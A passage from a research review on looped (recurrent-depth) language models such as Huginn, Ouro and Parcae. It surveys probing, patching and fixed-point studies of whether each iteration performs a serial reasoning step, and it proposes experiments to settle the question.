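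This is better evidence for serial computation than a correlation between difficulty and stopping time, because the formula predicts a specific number of iterations before the run begins, without using the model's confidence. The patching experiments described earlier also support the explanation behind the formula.

The formula still assumes that the speed stays constant. The S₅ models slowed down after the largest number of iterations used in training, so the formula would probably stop them too early on inputs twice the training length. It also relies on an unusually simple measure of difficulty, since each additional move adds exactly one multiplication.

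### What a similar rule for text would need

Zhang and colleagues did not apply the formula to Huginn or Ouro. They note that doing so would first require separating differences in convergence time from differences in tokenization and format.

Researchers would need to measure difficulty by the number of reasoning steps instead of the length of the input. "The spouse of the performer of Imagine" and "the person married to the musician who performed the song Imagine" have different numbers of tokens, but both require two steps. Even the number of steps may be misleading, because a model that has memorized the answer as a single fact may need only one lookup.

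Researchers would also need to measure the model's speed on questions whose intermediate answers they know, and use patching to check that later answers depend on earlier ones. The speed would have to stay the same across topics, wordings and chain lengths. A constant speed is hard to distinguish from a parallel method in Ouro's four iterations, so a model trained with more iterations would be easier to test. The model would also have to answer without written reasoning, which would let it spread the steps across tokens.

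A useful experiment would vary the number of hops while keeping the model's final uncertainty roughly constant, then vary the uncertainty while keeping the number of hops fixed. If iterations correspond to steps, the number of iterations needed should change with the number of hops but not with the uncertainty. For a model that takes one hop per iteration, stopping one iteration early should also leave it at the previous entity in the chain. If the number of iterations follows uncertainty instead, a confidence threshold may still be a good stopping rule, but it would not measure how many steps the model had taken.

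## What has been measured inside looped language models

The clearest evidence that iterations correspond to the steps of an algorithm comes from small models trained on tasks with a known algorithm. Language models learn from ordinary text, and nobody knows beforehand what procedure they use to predict the next word. Researchers have therefore looked for intermediate results that a question requires, such as the 6 in 2 × 3 + 1, and for patterns that repeat from one iteration to the next.

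### Four models and their training

Most of this work uses Huginn, Ouro, retrofitted Llama and Parcae. A team led by Sean McLeish made retrofitted Llama by converting an ordinary pretrained model into a looped transformer. They kept some early and late layers as a prelude and coda and repeated the layers between them. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (*Parcae*, 2026) trained their model from scratch and looped the middle third of its layers. The table gives the design of each family and uses a model based on OLMo to represent the retrofitted series.

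| Model | Layers in block | Prelude + coda | Input injection | Iterations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | 2 + 2 | yes | random, average 32 |
| Ouro, 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters | 24 and 48 | none | no | always 4 |
| Retrofitted OLMo | 6 | 4 + 4 | yes | random, average 16 |
| Parcae, 1.3 billion parameters | 8 | 8 + 8 | yes | random, average 8 |

Ouro's training scored the prediction after every iteration. Huginn's training scored only the final prediction and sent gradients back through only about eight iterations. Parcae's training also scored the final prediction, but drew the number of iterations separately for each sequence instead of once for the whole batch.

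That last choice strongly affects results after the first iteration. When Prairie and colleagues started drawing an iteration count for each sequence, a small model's prediction error after one iteration fell from 8.99 to 3.38. Its error after eight iterations was almost the same either way (2.97 and 2.98). A poor readout after the first iteration may therefore reflect how the iteration counts were chosen in training rather than how much the model has computed.

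### Three-number arithmetic in Huginn

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn questions such as (9 + 8) × 2 and used instructions and examples to make it answer without written reasoning. With 16 iterations, Huginn answered 19% of 2,000 questions correctly. They then selected 67 correctly answered questions whose intermediate and final results were different single digits.

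Lu and colleagues tracked how Huginn ranked the intermediate and final results of problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 among likely next tokens. Both results rose quickly in the first few iterations, and the final result generally ranked higher. If Huginn had worked through the problem in order, the 6 should have risen before the 7. The two results swapped ranks around the sixth iteration in most examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer in light of the intermediate result, but they did not test this.

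Even the rise of the intermediate result, 6, is hard to interpret, because the comparison token was "the". Any digit should overtake "the" once the model is predicting a number. Comparing the 6 with a digit unrelated to the question would have been more informative.

The two decoding methods also disagreed. One was the logit lens, and the other passed the hidden state through Huginn's coda before applying the output head. After the block's fourth layer, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly numbers and the coda gave words such as "answer". Lu and colleagues therefore used the logit lens only after the third layer and the coda only after the fourth.

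This is weak evidence that Huginn lacks intermediate results. Huginn is poor at the task, so some of its 67 correct answers may be guesses. The researchers also used no trained probes or patching, which matters because in most of Sesodia and colleagues' cycle-walking models, probes could find the intermediate nodes even though the output head showed only the final answer.

Huginn's later iterations add almost no useful reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 3.11% with four iterations to 4.93% with 32, then stayed level up to 256. With written reasoning and 64 iterations, it scored 24.87% under strict marking.

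*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) found that the smaller Ouro model's accuracy without written reasoning rose from 6.5% after one iteration to 23% after four. But nearly all of the gain came in the second iteration. That iteration also improved Ouro's results on tests without arithmetic, so it may simply make the model better at predicting text.

### A faint intermediate result in Ouro

Trained probes might also have missed Huginn's intermediate results. Merin tested how well probes detect something much simpler, a digit copied from the question. He wrote ten versions of each question that differed only in that digit, so any difference between their hidden states at the end of the prompt had to come from the digit. In the smaller Ouro model, a probe that used these differences identified the digit with 92% to 97% accuracy. A standard probe, which used one prompt at a time, was right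 15% to 23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Even after training on more than 5,000 questions, the best standard probe reached only 36%.

Successful probes can also mislead. Merin found that an irrelevant number and even a colour word left traces in the same hidden state. A probe that seems to find a + b may therefore be reading a and b separately and adding them itself.

To avoid this problem, Merin used word problems with the answer a + b − c and matched versions with the answer a − b − c. Just before Ouro wrote the last digit of its answer, its hidden state contained a faint signal that tracked a + b in the first version and a − b in the second. The copied inputs, the answer and any carrying or borrowing did not fully explain this signal, which accounted for less than 1% of the remaining variation in the state.

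The signal still does not show that Ouro computed a + b first, because the model could have found the answer directly, and its state could then reflect the answer plus c, which equals a + b. When Merin replaced the part of the state that represented a + b, the digit Ouro wrote changed as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% when a random part was replaced. The intermediate result is faintly readable in the state, but whether the model uses it remains open.

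### A fixed point for every layer

Blayney and colleagues studied the models' overall behaviour instead of looking for particular results. They began with a block that has reached a fixed point, which means that it outputs the same state it receives. The state can still change inside the block. In a block of three layers, for example, the first might turn state p into q, the second q into r, and the third r back into p, so that the state keeps moving around a closed path. They prove that each layer then has its own fixed point, meaning that its output is the same in every iteration.

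Blayney and colleagues ran looped models on 256 GSM8K problems and measured how far each layer's output at each iteration was from its output at the 128th. In Huginn, retrofitted Llama and the 770-million-parameter Parcae, every layer settled quickly. The smaller Ouro model kept drifting. Geiping and colleagues had reported that Huginn's state sometimes orbits instead of settling when a prompt involves numbers, but Blayney's group found this rare.

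Ouro's drift may depend on model size. Olszowiec and colleagues ran both Ouro models for six iterations and counted a token as settled if its last updates were less than a quarter the size of its first. By this looser standard, 93% to 96% of tokens settled in the larger model and 10% to 19% in the smaller one.

A looped model can settle into a fixed point without any training. Blayney and colleagues built untrained 12-layer models with random weights. With input injection, the models were stable under most arrangements of normalization (the operations that rescale the hidden state), but without it they were stable under none. Ouro's arrangement was unstable even with injection. A trained language model may therefore reach a fixed point because of its architecture, so convergence alone is poor evidence that it learned to refine answers.

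Attention patterns also repeated over eight iterations, with each layer's pattern most similar to that same layer's pattern in other iterations. This was true even of Ouro, although its behaviour changed when it ran for many more iterations.

### Each iteration resembles a whole forward pass

Research on ordinary transformers describes three rough stages. Early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers build representations that are useful for many tasks, and late layers refine the prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues measured the first stage with a mixing score:

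mixing score = average over positions i of (entropy of the attention from position i) / log i

The entropy score measures how widely attention spreads. It is 0 if every position attends to a single token and 1 if every position spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens.

The looped models repeated the cycle of mixing scores in every iteration, instead of mixing in early iterations and refining in late ones. Ouro's cycle resembled that of ordinary Llama models, and Parcae's resembled that of a similar model trained with only one iteration. In retrofitted Llama, the prelude and coda handled the first and last stages while the block repeated the middle ones. Huginn's scores also repeated, but they did not match those of any ordinary transformer the researchers knew of.

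Two other measurements gave broadly similar results. Linear probes for the answers to multiple-choice science questions worked best on the middle layers of a pass, and the logit lens became more accurate towards the end of the pass. In Ouro's later iterations, the logit lens became less accurate in the early layers, then recovered in later ones. The early layers seem to turn an almost finished prediction back into a form that the rest of the block can work on.

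This suggests that one iteration in these models usually does more than one hop or one addition. Ouro's block has 24 or 48 layers, enough to read the context, process it and make a prediction. In the cycle-walking experiments, even an eight-layer block performed several hops per iteration.

Repeated stages do not rule out reasoning steps, because the mixing score measures how widely a layer attends, not which tokens it reads. The invented hop-by-hop model could read one edge per iteration, a different one each time, and still get the same score. Olszowiec and colleagues found a related contrast in Ouro, whose attention heads kept broadly the same roles across iterations, while the smaller model's attention to an answer stated in the prompt increased sixteenfold within two iterations.

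The layers of Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae settle to fixed points, so any serial reasoning in these models has to take place before then.

Most predictions settle even earlier than the hidden states. In six of the eight models that Olszowiec and colleagues tested, 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer reached their final prediction in the first iteration. Huginn was slower, with 33% decided in the first iteration and 90% only by the eighth to eleventh. Predictions switched at nearly the same rate on harder mathematics problems as on easier ones. But most words in a written answer are easy to predict, and a model can handle a harder problem by writing a longer answer, so a few tokens could need several steps without much effect on these averages.

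### Changing the spectral radius

To test whether stability helps a model run for longer, Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae that differed mainly in one number. Parcae's update has the form

h(t+1) = A · h(t) + B · e + R(h(t), e)

where e is the injected input and R is the contribution of the attention and feed-forward layers. The matrix A controls how much of the old state carries over directly. Prairie and colleagues had found that training runs failed when A's spectral radius reached 1 or more, so they designed Parcae to keep it below 1.

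Blayney and colleagues replaced A with a single number ρ, which then equals the spectral radius, and trained 140-million-parameter models with values of ρ from 0.25 to 1.0. They trained the models with eight iterations on average and never more than 16, then ran them for up to 128 iterations.

With ρ = 0.25, the hidden state stayed about the same size, predictions remained equally good, and the mixing stages kept repeating. With ρ = 1.0, the state kept growing, predictions got worse beyond the iteration counts used in training, and the stages drifted.

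This experiment is better evidence than comparisons between Ouro and Huginn, because those two models differ in many ways. It shows that stability can make extra iterations harmless, but not that stability makes them useful, since the stable model's predictions did not keep improving. Blayney and colleagues say it is unclear whether settling down helps or restricts reasoning.

A low ρ also makes intermediate results harder to store. With ρ = 0.25, less than 2% of a state carries over directly after three iterations. To keep a result longer, the model has to write it again using its attention and feed-forward layers.

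### Small updates and larger drift

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, studied a different layout, a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 with three separate looped blocks (layer 4, layers 5–6, and layer 7). They measured the size of each update to the hidden state and the angle between consecutive updates.

Within each block, the updates shrank rapidly over five to ten iterations. Consecutive updates also became less aligned as training progressed. Pappone and colleagues describe them as increasingly orthogonal, but their cosine similarity settled at about 0.5 to 0.65 (angles of roughly 50 to 60 degrees), so they still pointed partly the same way.

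The state moved much further between blocks than in a typical iteration. Pappone and colleagues conclude that iterations make small refinements while the sequence of blocks produces a larger drift. The size of the contrast depends partly on their measure, which divides the jump between blocks by the average update within a block. Adding more tiny late updates lowers that average and so increases the ratio. Each block also mixed random noise into its input, which may have enlarged the jumps.

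The shrinking updates, like convergence in general, are consistent with both refinement and a serial algorithm that finishes early. A small update can still change one crucial part of the state, such as the current node in a walk. Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence shows how the state moves but does not identify the mechanism.

### One repeated program or a deeper stack

A looped transformer could behave like one program run repeatedly, or like a deeper transformer that reuses its weights. Wang and Reid compared these descriptions using the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to the hidden state at one layer affects the state at a later one. They averaged these effects over 1,000 passages of text for the larger Ouro model, for Huginn and for an ordinary transformer.

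Ouro looked like an ordinary stack of 192 layers in measurements of effects on the final output. Two uses of the same layer in different iterations were no more alike than any two layers (0.676 against 0.711), and only their distance from the output mattered.

When Wang and Reid measured effects on the end of each iteration instead, the pattern repeated. Layers at the same position in different iterations had an average similarity of 0.885 in Ouro, compared with 0.555 for random pairs, and they matched almost exactly in Huginn. Wang and Reid conclude that both descriptions are correct from different points of view.

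Bellman-Ford would give the same two results. Every round does the same thing, but the effect of a change on the final answer depends on when the change happens. On the five-node graph, lowering C's distance after the third round changes the final distance to D, but lowering it after the fourth and last round does not. Ouro's resemblance to a deeper stack is therefore not evidence against a repeated algorithm. The repeated pattern does not establish one either, because it is only an average.

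### Recomputing instead of continuing

Wang and Reid also looked for unstated concepts in individual prompts. For "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the lens showed words such as "footwear" and "shoe" in Ouro's first iteration and "Italy" in the second. For an easier question, the correct answer, "Paris", was already the top prediction after the first iteration. These examples look like reasoning steps, but there are only a few of them, and the last two iterations mostly kept what the second had produced.

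If each iteration continued from the last one's result, changing an intermediate concept once should change the answer. Wang and Reid tested this in Ouro by replacing such concepts. The answer changed to match in 38% of trials when they replaced the concept in the second, third and fourth iterations, but in only 21% when they replaced it in the second alone. In the failed trials with a single replacement, the new answer rose at first, and then the original one recovered. Later iterations seem to recompute the concept from the rest of the prompt, much as the self-correcting version of Bellman-Ford recovers from a wrong distance.

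Huginn relies on recomputation even more. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable from about the second iteration to the sixteenth. But when Wang and Reid cut off the injected input halfway through a run, the answer faded within one iteration. When they switched to the input from a prompt that differed in one word, Huginn gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when they switched after about 12 of the 16 iterations.

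The last four or so iterations were therefore enough to answer those questions without essential results from earlier ones. This is evidence against Huginn spreading a long chain of steps over its iterations, at least on short factual prompts. Harder questions might need more iterations.

### Moving attention queries to an earlier iteration

The most detailed patching evidence comes from *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026). Each prompt described four people, each with a different box, and the colour in each box. A two-hop question asked for the colour in Bob's box, so the model had to find his box first. After one iteration, the smaller Ouro model chose the right colour 58% of the time and the larger one 65%. After three iterations, they reached 94% and 99.5%. Both models answered at least 95% of one-hop questions correctly from the first iteration, so the later iterations mainly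 helped them combine the two facts.

Mu and Wang traced much of this gain to attention queries. A query represents the information sought at a position, and attention compares it with keys at other positions to select which values to read. They took the third iteration's queries at the end of the prompt and inserted them into the first iteration, at the same layers and heads.

This corrected 90% of the questions that the smaller model got wrong after one iteration and right after three, and 97% of such questions for the larger model. Queries from a different question gave the right colour only 24% and 21% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four colours. In the opposite test, keeping the first iteration's queries throughout the run removed the whole gain from later iterations. Keeping the first iteration's values for the two relevant facts also removed it, so the later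 iterations must update more than the queries.

Mu and Wang inserted queries taken from a prompt in which the same person had a different box. These queries often directed the models to that box. The models gave the colour that their own prompt listed for it in 45% and 48% of cases, and the other prompt's answer in 13% and 8%. This resembles the demanding patching test in which a model has to continue from a copied node along its own edges. However, the box does not fully explain the result, because in 35% of cases the larger model chose the colour on the line where the other prompt's answer had appeared.

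These experiments suggest that Ouro uses an intermediate result to look up its answer, but not that it takes one hop per iteration. Ouro could answer most two-hop questions after a single pass through its 24 or 48 layers. The researchers inserted a separate query at every layer, so the test does not show when the model found the box.

The effect was much weaker on questions built from Wikipedia passages. The inserted queries corrected 34% of the larger model's errors, compared with 19% for queries from a different question, and did not clearly help the smaller model. Mu and Wang also could not show that the queries still directed the larger model to the intermediate entity.

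## Does step-by-step structure carry over to natural language?

The evidence that Ouro looks up intermediate results gets weaker as questions get closer to ordinary text. In the larger model, inserted queries corrected 97% of first-iteration errors on the questions about boxes, but only 34% on those built from Wikipedia passages. When Mu and Wang shuffled the facts about the boxes, added distracting sentences or changed the wording, the queries corrected between 44% and 77% of errors. Inserting the queries only in the last quarter of the layers raised the Wikipedia figure to 63%, but queries from an unrelated question then corrected 33%, so about half of the effect did not depend on the question.

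The smaller Ouro model's results are harder to explain. Later iterations raised its accuracy on the Wikipedia questions from 78% to 93%, but the inserted queries corrected only 7% of its errors, about the same as queries from other questions (6%). The later iterations must have helped in some other way, perhaps not by combining facts. When Mu and Wang froze parts of the attention computation, accuracy fell about as much on questions that already named the intermediate entity as on those that didn't.

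Neither Ouro model was trained on these tasks, so the results are direct evidence about what pretraining produces. Ordinary text differs from graph walks in several ways that could explain why the evidence is weaker.

### What training on text does not require

To continue "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to predict "Yoko Ono". It can identify John Lennon at any iteration, or skip that step if it has memorized the answer. Ouro's training scores the prediction after every iteration against the same next word, so predicting "John" after the first iteration would raise the loss. This discourages the model from outputting intermediate answers, but it could still store Lennon in a form the output head doesn't read.

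The cycle-walking models of Sesodia and colleagues also had no training signal for intermediate nodes, so the lack of one cannot be the whole explanation. But those models were trained on every number of hops, which made each intermediate node the right answer to some shorter question. Each prompt also had a new cycle, so memorizing answers would not have helped. Sesodia and colleagues point out that ordinary pretraining has neither a correct node at every step nor training at every length, and they do not claim that hop-by-hop walks would appear without these conditions.

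Text also doesn't indicate how many iterations a token should get, so training on it doesn't set deadlines like those that fixed the pace of Zhang and colleagues' models. The same number of iterations has to work for a comma and for the answer to a sum. Easy tokens are much more common, so training mostly rewards a block that predicts the next word straight away. In most looped language models, the first iteration settles most answer tokens. Olszowiec and colleagues found one sign of extra work on harder inputs. On arithmetic problems, Huginn's top prediction changed 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers. That could reflect a longer calculation or just more uncertainty.

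However, a model may still work step by step when the number of iterations doesn't match the question's difficulty. Kohli and colleagues drew the number of iterations at random for some of their models, because in practice nobody knows a question's difficulty in advance, and these models still learned to follow long chains of facts.

Sesodia and colleagues suggest that Huginn's training may also have made steps less likely by sending gradients back through only the last eight iterations. If Huginn found Lennon in its fifth iteration and used him in its thirtieth, no gradient from the answer would reach the fifth iteration, so training could not directly reward storing him there. The block could learn to store such results only from cases where it found and used them within the last eight iterations. This explanation is plausible but untested, and there is some evidence against it. Bansal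 and colleagues also ran their networks for a random number of iterations without gradients, and their prefix-sum networks still seemed to work serially. Training the cycle-walking models with Huginn's schedule would test the explanation directly.

### Other demands on the same layers

On a cycle, every hop requires the same operation, finding an edge in a list. But a question in prose may require a fact from the prompt, a fact stored in the weights and a sum, and a model may handle these at different depths. Merin found such a difference in Qwen2.5-7B, an untied transformer with 28 layers. Given "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", the model represented the country at the position of the city's name from about layer 4. On two-step sums with single digits, replacing one of the original numbers at its own position after layer 22 still often changed the answer.

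In a looped transformer, the number of iterations could then depend on where the block stores each fact. Suppose a block of 24 layers identifies Lennon in layer 10. If it stores the name of his spouse in layer 15, it can retrieve the name in the same iteration. If it stores the name in layer 5, it can't retrieve it until the next iteration. The same two-step question could therefore take either one or two iterations.

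The layers also have to keep processing language. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested untied transformers on family stories. One story states that Michael has a son called John and that John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model must complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". Each story required the model to combine between two and ten relationships. In several of the larger pretrained models, the right answer began to appear a few layers earlier when there were fewer relationships to combine. Most of the smaller models showed no such difference.

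Curth and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories in two ways. When they updated all the weights, the models spread the work over much more of their depth, and the answers to longer stories appeared in later layers, but the models lost their general language ability. When they made only small changes to the attention weights, the models kept that ability and still used their early layers to assemble words from tokens. In these models, answers to short and long stories became readable at about the same depth.

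Curth and colleagues conclude that preserving language ability probably limits which layers are free for reasoning. The comparison does not isolate this cause, because the second method also changed far fewer weights. If they are right, looping would not remove this limit. Ouro seems to repeat all the stages of ordinary language processing in every iteration, so even an iteration that only needed to look up one fact would use many of its layers for other work.

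In models with a prelude and coda, some of the steps may happen outside the loop. Parcae has 16 layers outside its looped block of eight, and Sesodia and colleagues found that eight layers can complete several hops, so a two-hop question might not need the later iterations. This cannot explain the results for Ouro, which has no prelude or coda, and is a weaker explanation for Huginn, which has only four layers outside its block.

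### Steps in written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning needs to take fewer steps internally. Once it has written 6 as the result of 2 × 3, it only has to add 1 to finish 2 × 3 + 1. It learns to write out these steps from worked solutions in its training text. Lu and colleagues found that Huginn relies heavily on written steps when solving school mathematics problems.

Merin tested whether Qwen2.5-7B works out intermediate results when it has to answer directly. The problems had the form B = 2 + 3, A = 4 + B, and he used only those the model answered correctly. In every layer, he replaced the model's entire state at the five positions between B's equation and the position that produces the answer with the state from a problem where B was different. If the model had stored B at those positions, the answer should have changed to match the new B, but it did so in only 0.2% to 0.3%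 of pairs. Replacing one of the original numbers at its own position produced the expected change in 88% to 90% of pairs.

So the model did not store B by itself at those five positions. A related test changed 8% of answers, so the model may have carried something weaker, such as a combination of B and the other number. Qwen2.5-7B is not looped, but looped language models learn from similar text and can also do serial work in the tokens they write, which makes internal steps less necessary but does not rule them out.

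### What existing tests could have missed

Huginn may also take steps that nobody has detected. Sesodia and colleagues attribute Lu and colleagues' negative result partly to the lack of trained probes. In the models Sesodia and colleagues studied, trained probes often detected hops that the logit lens missed.

With one of their seeds, the model produced a mixture of predictions somewhat like Huginn's. After iteration 13 of 16, its output head gave the second node, the third node and the answer a probability of about 0.28 each. The model still answered 96% of four-hop questions correctly. But probes found only weak traces of the second and third nodes in this model, so it is unclear whether it worked through the questions one hop at a time.

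Lu and colleagues also looked only at the last position in the prompt, but the model may use information stored at another position. In Merin's question about capitals, a simple classifier identified the country at the last position with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 on, but replacing the model's state there had no effect through layer 20. When Merin replaced the part of the state at the city's name that represented the country, the answer changed to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. Similarly, when Huginn calculates (9 + 8) × 2, it might store the 17 at the closing bracket, where Lu and colleagues did not look.

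Averages over many tokens can hide steps too. Curth and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found no link between difficulty and the depth a model uses, and suggest that these studies defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens. The result also depends on the method. In the models that kept their language ability, the logit lens showed no link between depth and story length, but patching showed that the models combined information over more layers in longer stories.

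These objections are stronger for Ouro than for Huginn. Huginn got most of Lu and colleagues' arithmetic questions wrong, so there may be little successful calculation to find. Wang and Reid also found that its last few iterations were enough for short factual prompts. Ouro answers nearly all the two-hop questions about boxes correctly, and patching suggests that it uses the intermediate box.

### Fine-tuning Ouro to take steps

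*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* tests what the language model Ouro can learn from a small amount of further training. In the first task, each prompt has ten sentences in shuffled order, such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob", and asks who has the letter after a given number of transfers. The researchers fine-tuned the larger Ouro model, with four iterations, for 200 updates on questions with one to four transfers, scoring only the final answer. They then froze the model and trained a linear map, applied before each of the last three iterations, on questions with up to eight transfers. The model correctly answered 251 of 256 eight-transfer questions with the map and none without it.

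Next, they ran the model without the map but copied in the attention patterns of 16 heads from the fourth iteration of the run with the map. This alone gave 248 correct answers. Copying the values instead, or using patterns from a different story or from the second iteration, gave none.

This result is stronger evidence about attention than about steps. By the fourth iteration, the run with the map may already have located the sentence containing the answer, and the copied patterns may just point to it. Another test used two stories that shared their first seven transfers but differed in the eighth. When the model read one story with patterns copied from the other, it named the eighth recipient in the story it was reading in 182 of 256 cases, so these heads read the last transfer from the prompt. Still, the model covered eight transfers in four iterations, so it cannot have followed just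 one transfer per iteration.

The second task comes closer to testing whether each iteration performs one step. The prompt contains 24 words, and each step deletes the leftmost pair of neighbouring opposites. From "hot near far cold open closed", the first step deletes "near far", the second "hot cold" and the third "open closed". The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Ouro for 500 updates with four iterations. One copy had to name the first deleted pair after the first iteration, the second pair after the second, and so on. It learned to make one deletion per iteration. The other copy had to name a requested pair after the fourth iteration. By the third iteration it already got 255 of 256 requests right, including 63 of 64 requests for the fourth deletion, so it did not keep to one deletion per iteration.

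The two models also differed in how well they adapted to later deletions. The researchers froze each model and trained a linear map on requests for up to eight deletions. For the fifth to eighth, the model trained on final answers reached 98% and the step-supervised model reached 8%. This fits the trade-off they found on graphs, but the comparison is less conclusive because the step-supervised model had never been trained to answer a request for a particular deletion, and there was only one model of each kind.

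The same researchers also built a looped transformer from Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, by repeating all 36 of its layers. They first trained it with four iterations on tasks such as doubling a number one to four times. They then froze it and trained a map for eight iterations, on tasks with up to eight repetitions. On questions with five to eight repetitions, the model got 26% right when stopped after four iterations and 90% when it continued to eight. Continuing without the map gave only 29%. The later iterations therefore did computation that the answer needed, but only after the map had been trained for eight iterations.

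These experiments show that training can build step-by-step computation into a language model, but not that pretraining does so, because each model was trained on the task before it was tested. If anything, the deletion results suggest that pretraining does not, because the model trained only on final answers did not learn to perform one step per iteration.

### An experiment that could decide the question

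To settle the question, researchers could pretrain otherwise identical looped language models on the same text with four, eight or 16 iterations. Further versions could draw the number of iterations at random, with and without Huginn's limit on gradients, to test Sesodia and colleagues' explanation. Another group should be trained on the same text plus a small share of stories with questions at every number of hops. If the tests found no steps even in this group, a negative result for the other models would be weak evidence that they lack steps.

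The test questions should be in prose but have known intermediate answers, as the family stories and letter transfers do. The facts should come in shuffled order with unfamiliar names, and the model should answer without writing out its reasoning. A separate set should use facts stored in the weights, to show whether retrieval changes how many iterations each step takes. The analysis should cover only questions the model answers correctly, because it may not have followed any steps when it answers wrongly.

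Probes should cover every iteration and every position in the prompt. As Merin recommends, researchers should first compare prompts that differ in a single word, to check that their methods can detect a value known to be present. They should also compare each probe with one that is given only the original facts, because a probe can combine two facts that the model has not combined.

Patching would then test whether the model uses what the probes find. Researchers could first replace whole states to see which positions matter. In a letter story, they could then replace the model's representation of who has the letter after two transfers with one from another story. If the model uses this representation, it should follow the remaining transfers in its own prompt from the new person and reach a name that answers neither original question.

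The views make different predictions about how the iteration budget affects the timing. The table shows when the identity of the person who has the letter after four transfers should become available. It assumes that, under the first two views, the model trained with eight iterations processes one transfer per iteration.

| View | Trained with 4 iterations | With 8 | With 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step per iteration | 4th | 4th | 4th |
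| Training sets the pace | 2nd | 4th | 8th |
| Parallel algorithm | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| Refinement | no fixed iteration | no fixed iteration | no fixed iteration |

Real models will be less regular, and a large block may complete several transfers in its first iteration, so the block should be small and the questions should range up to at least eight transfers. If the timing changed with the budget in models pretrained only on ordinary text, and patching confirmed that later answers depended on the intermediate people, the structure would have carried over. If this happened only in the models also trained on the stories, the others probably failed because of what ordinary text lacks, rather than because of the architecture. The main practical difficulty is that small language models may be unable to answer multi-hop questions without writing out the intermediate steps, and pretraining several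 larger models would be expensive.
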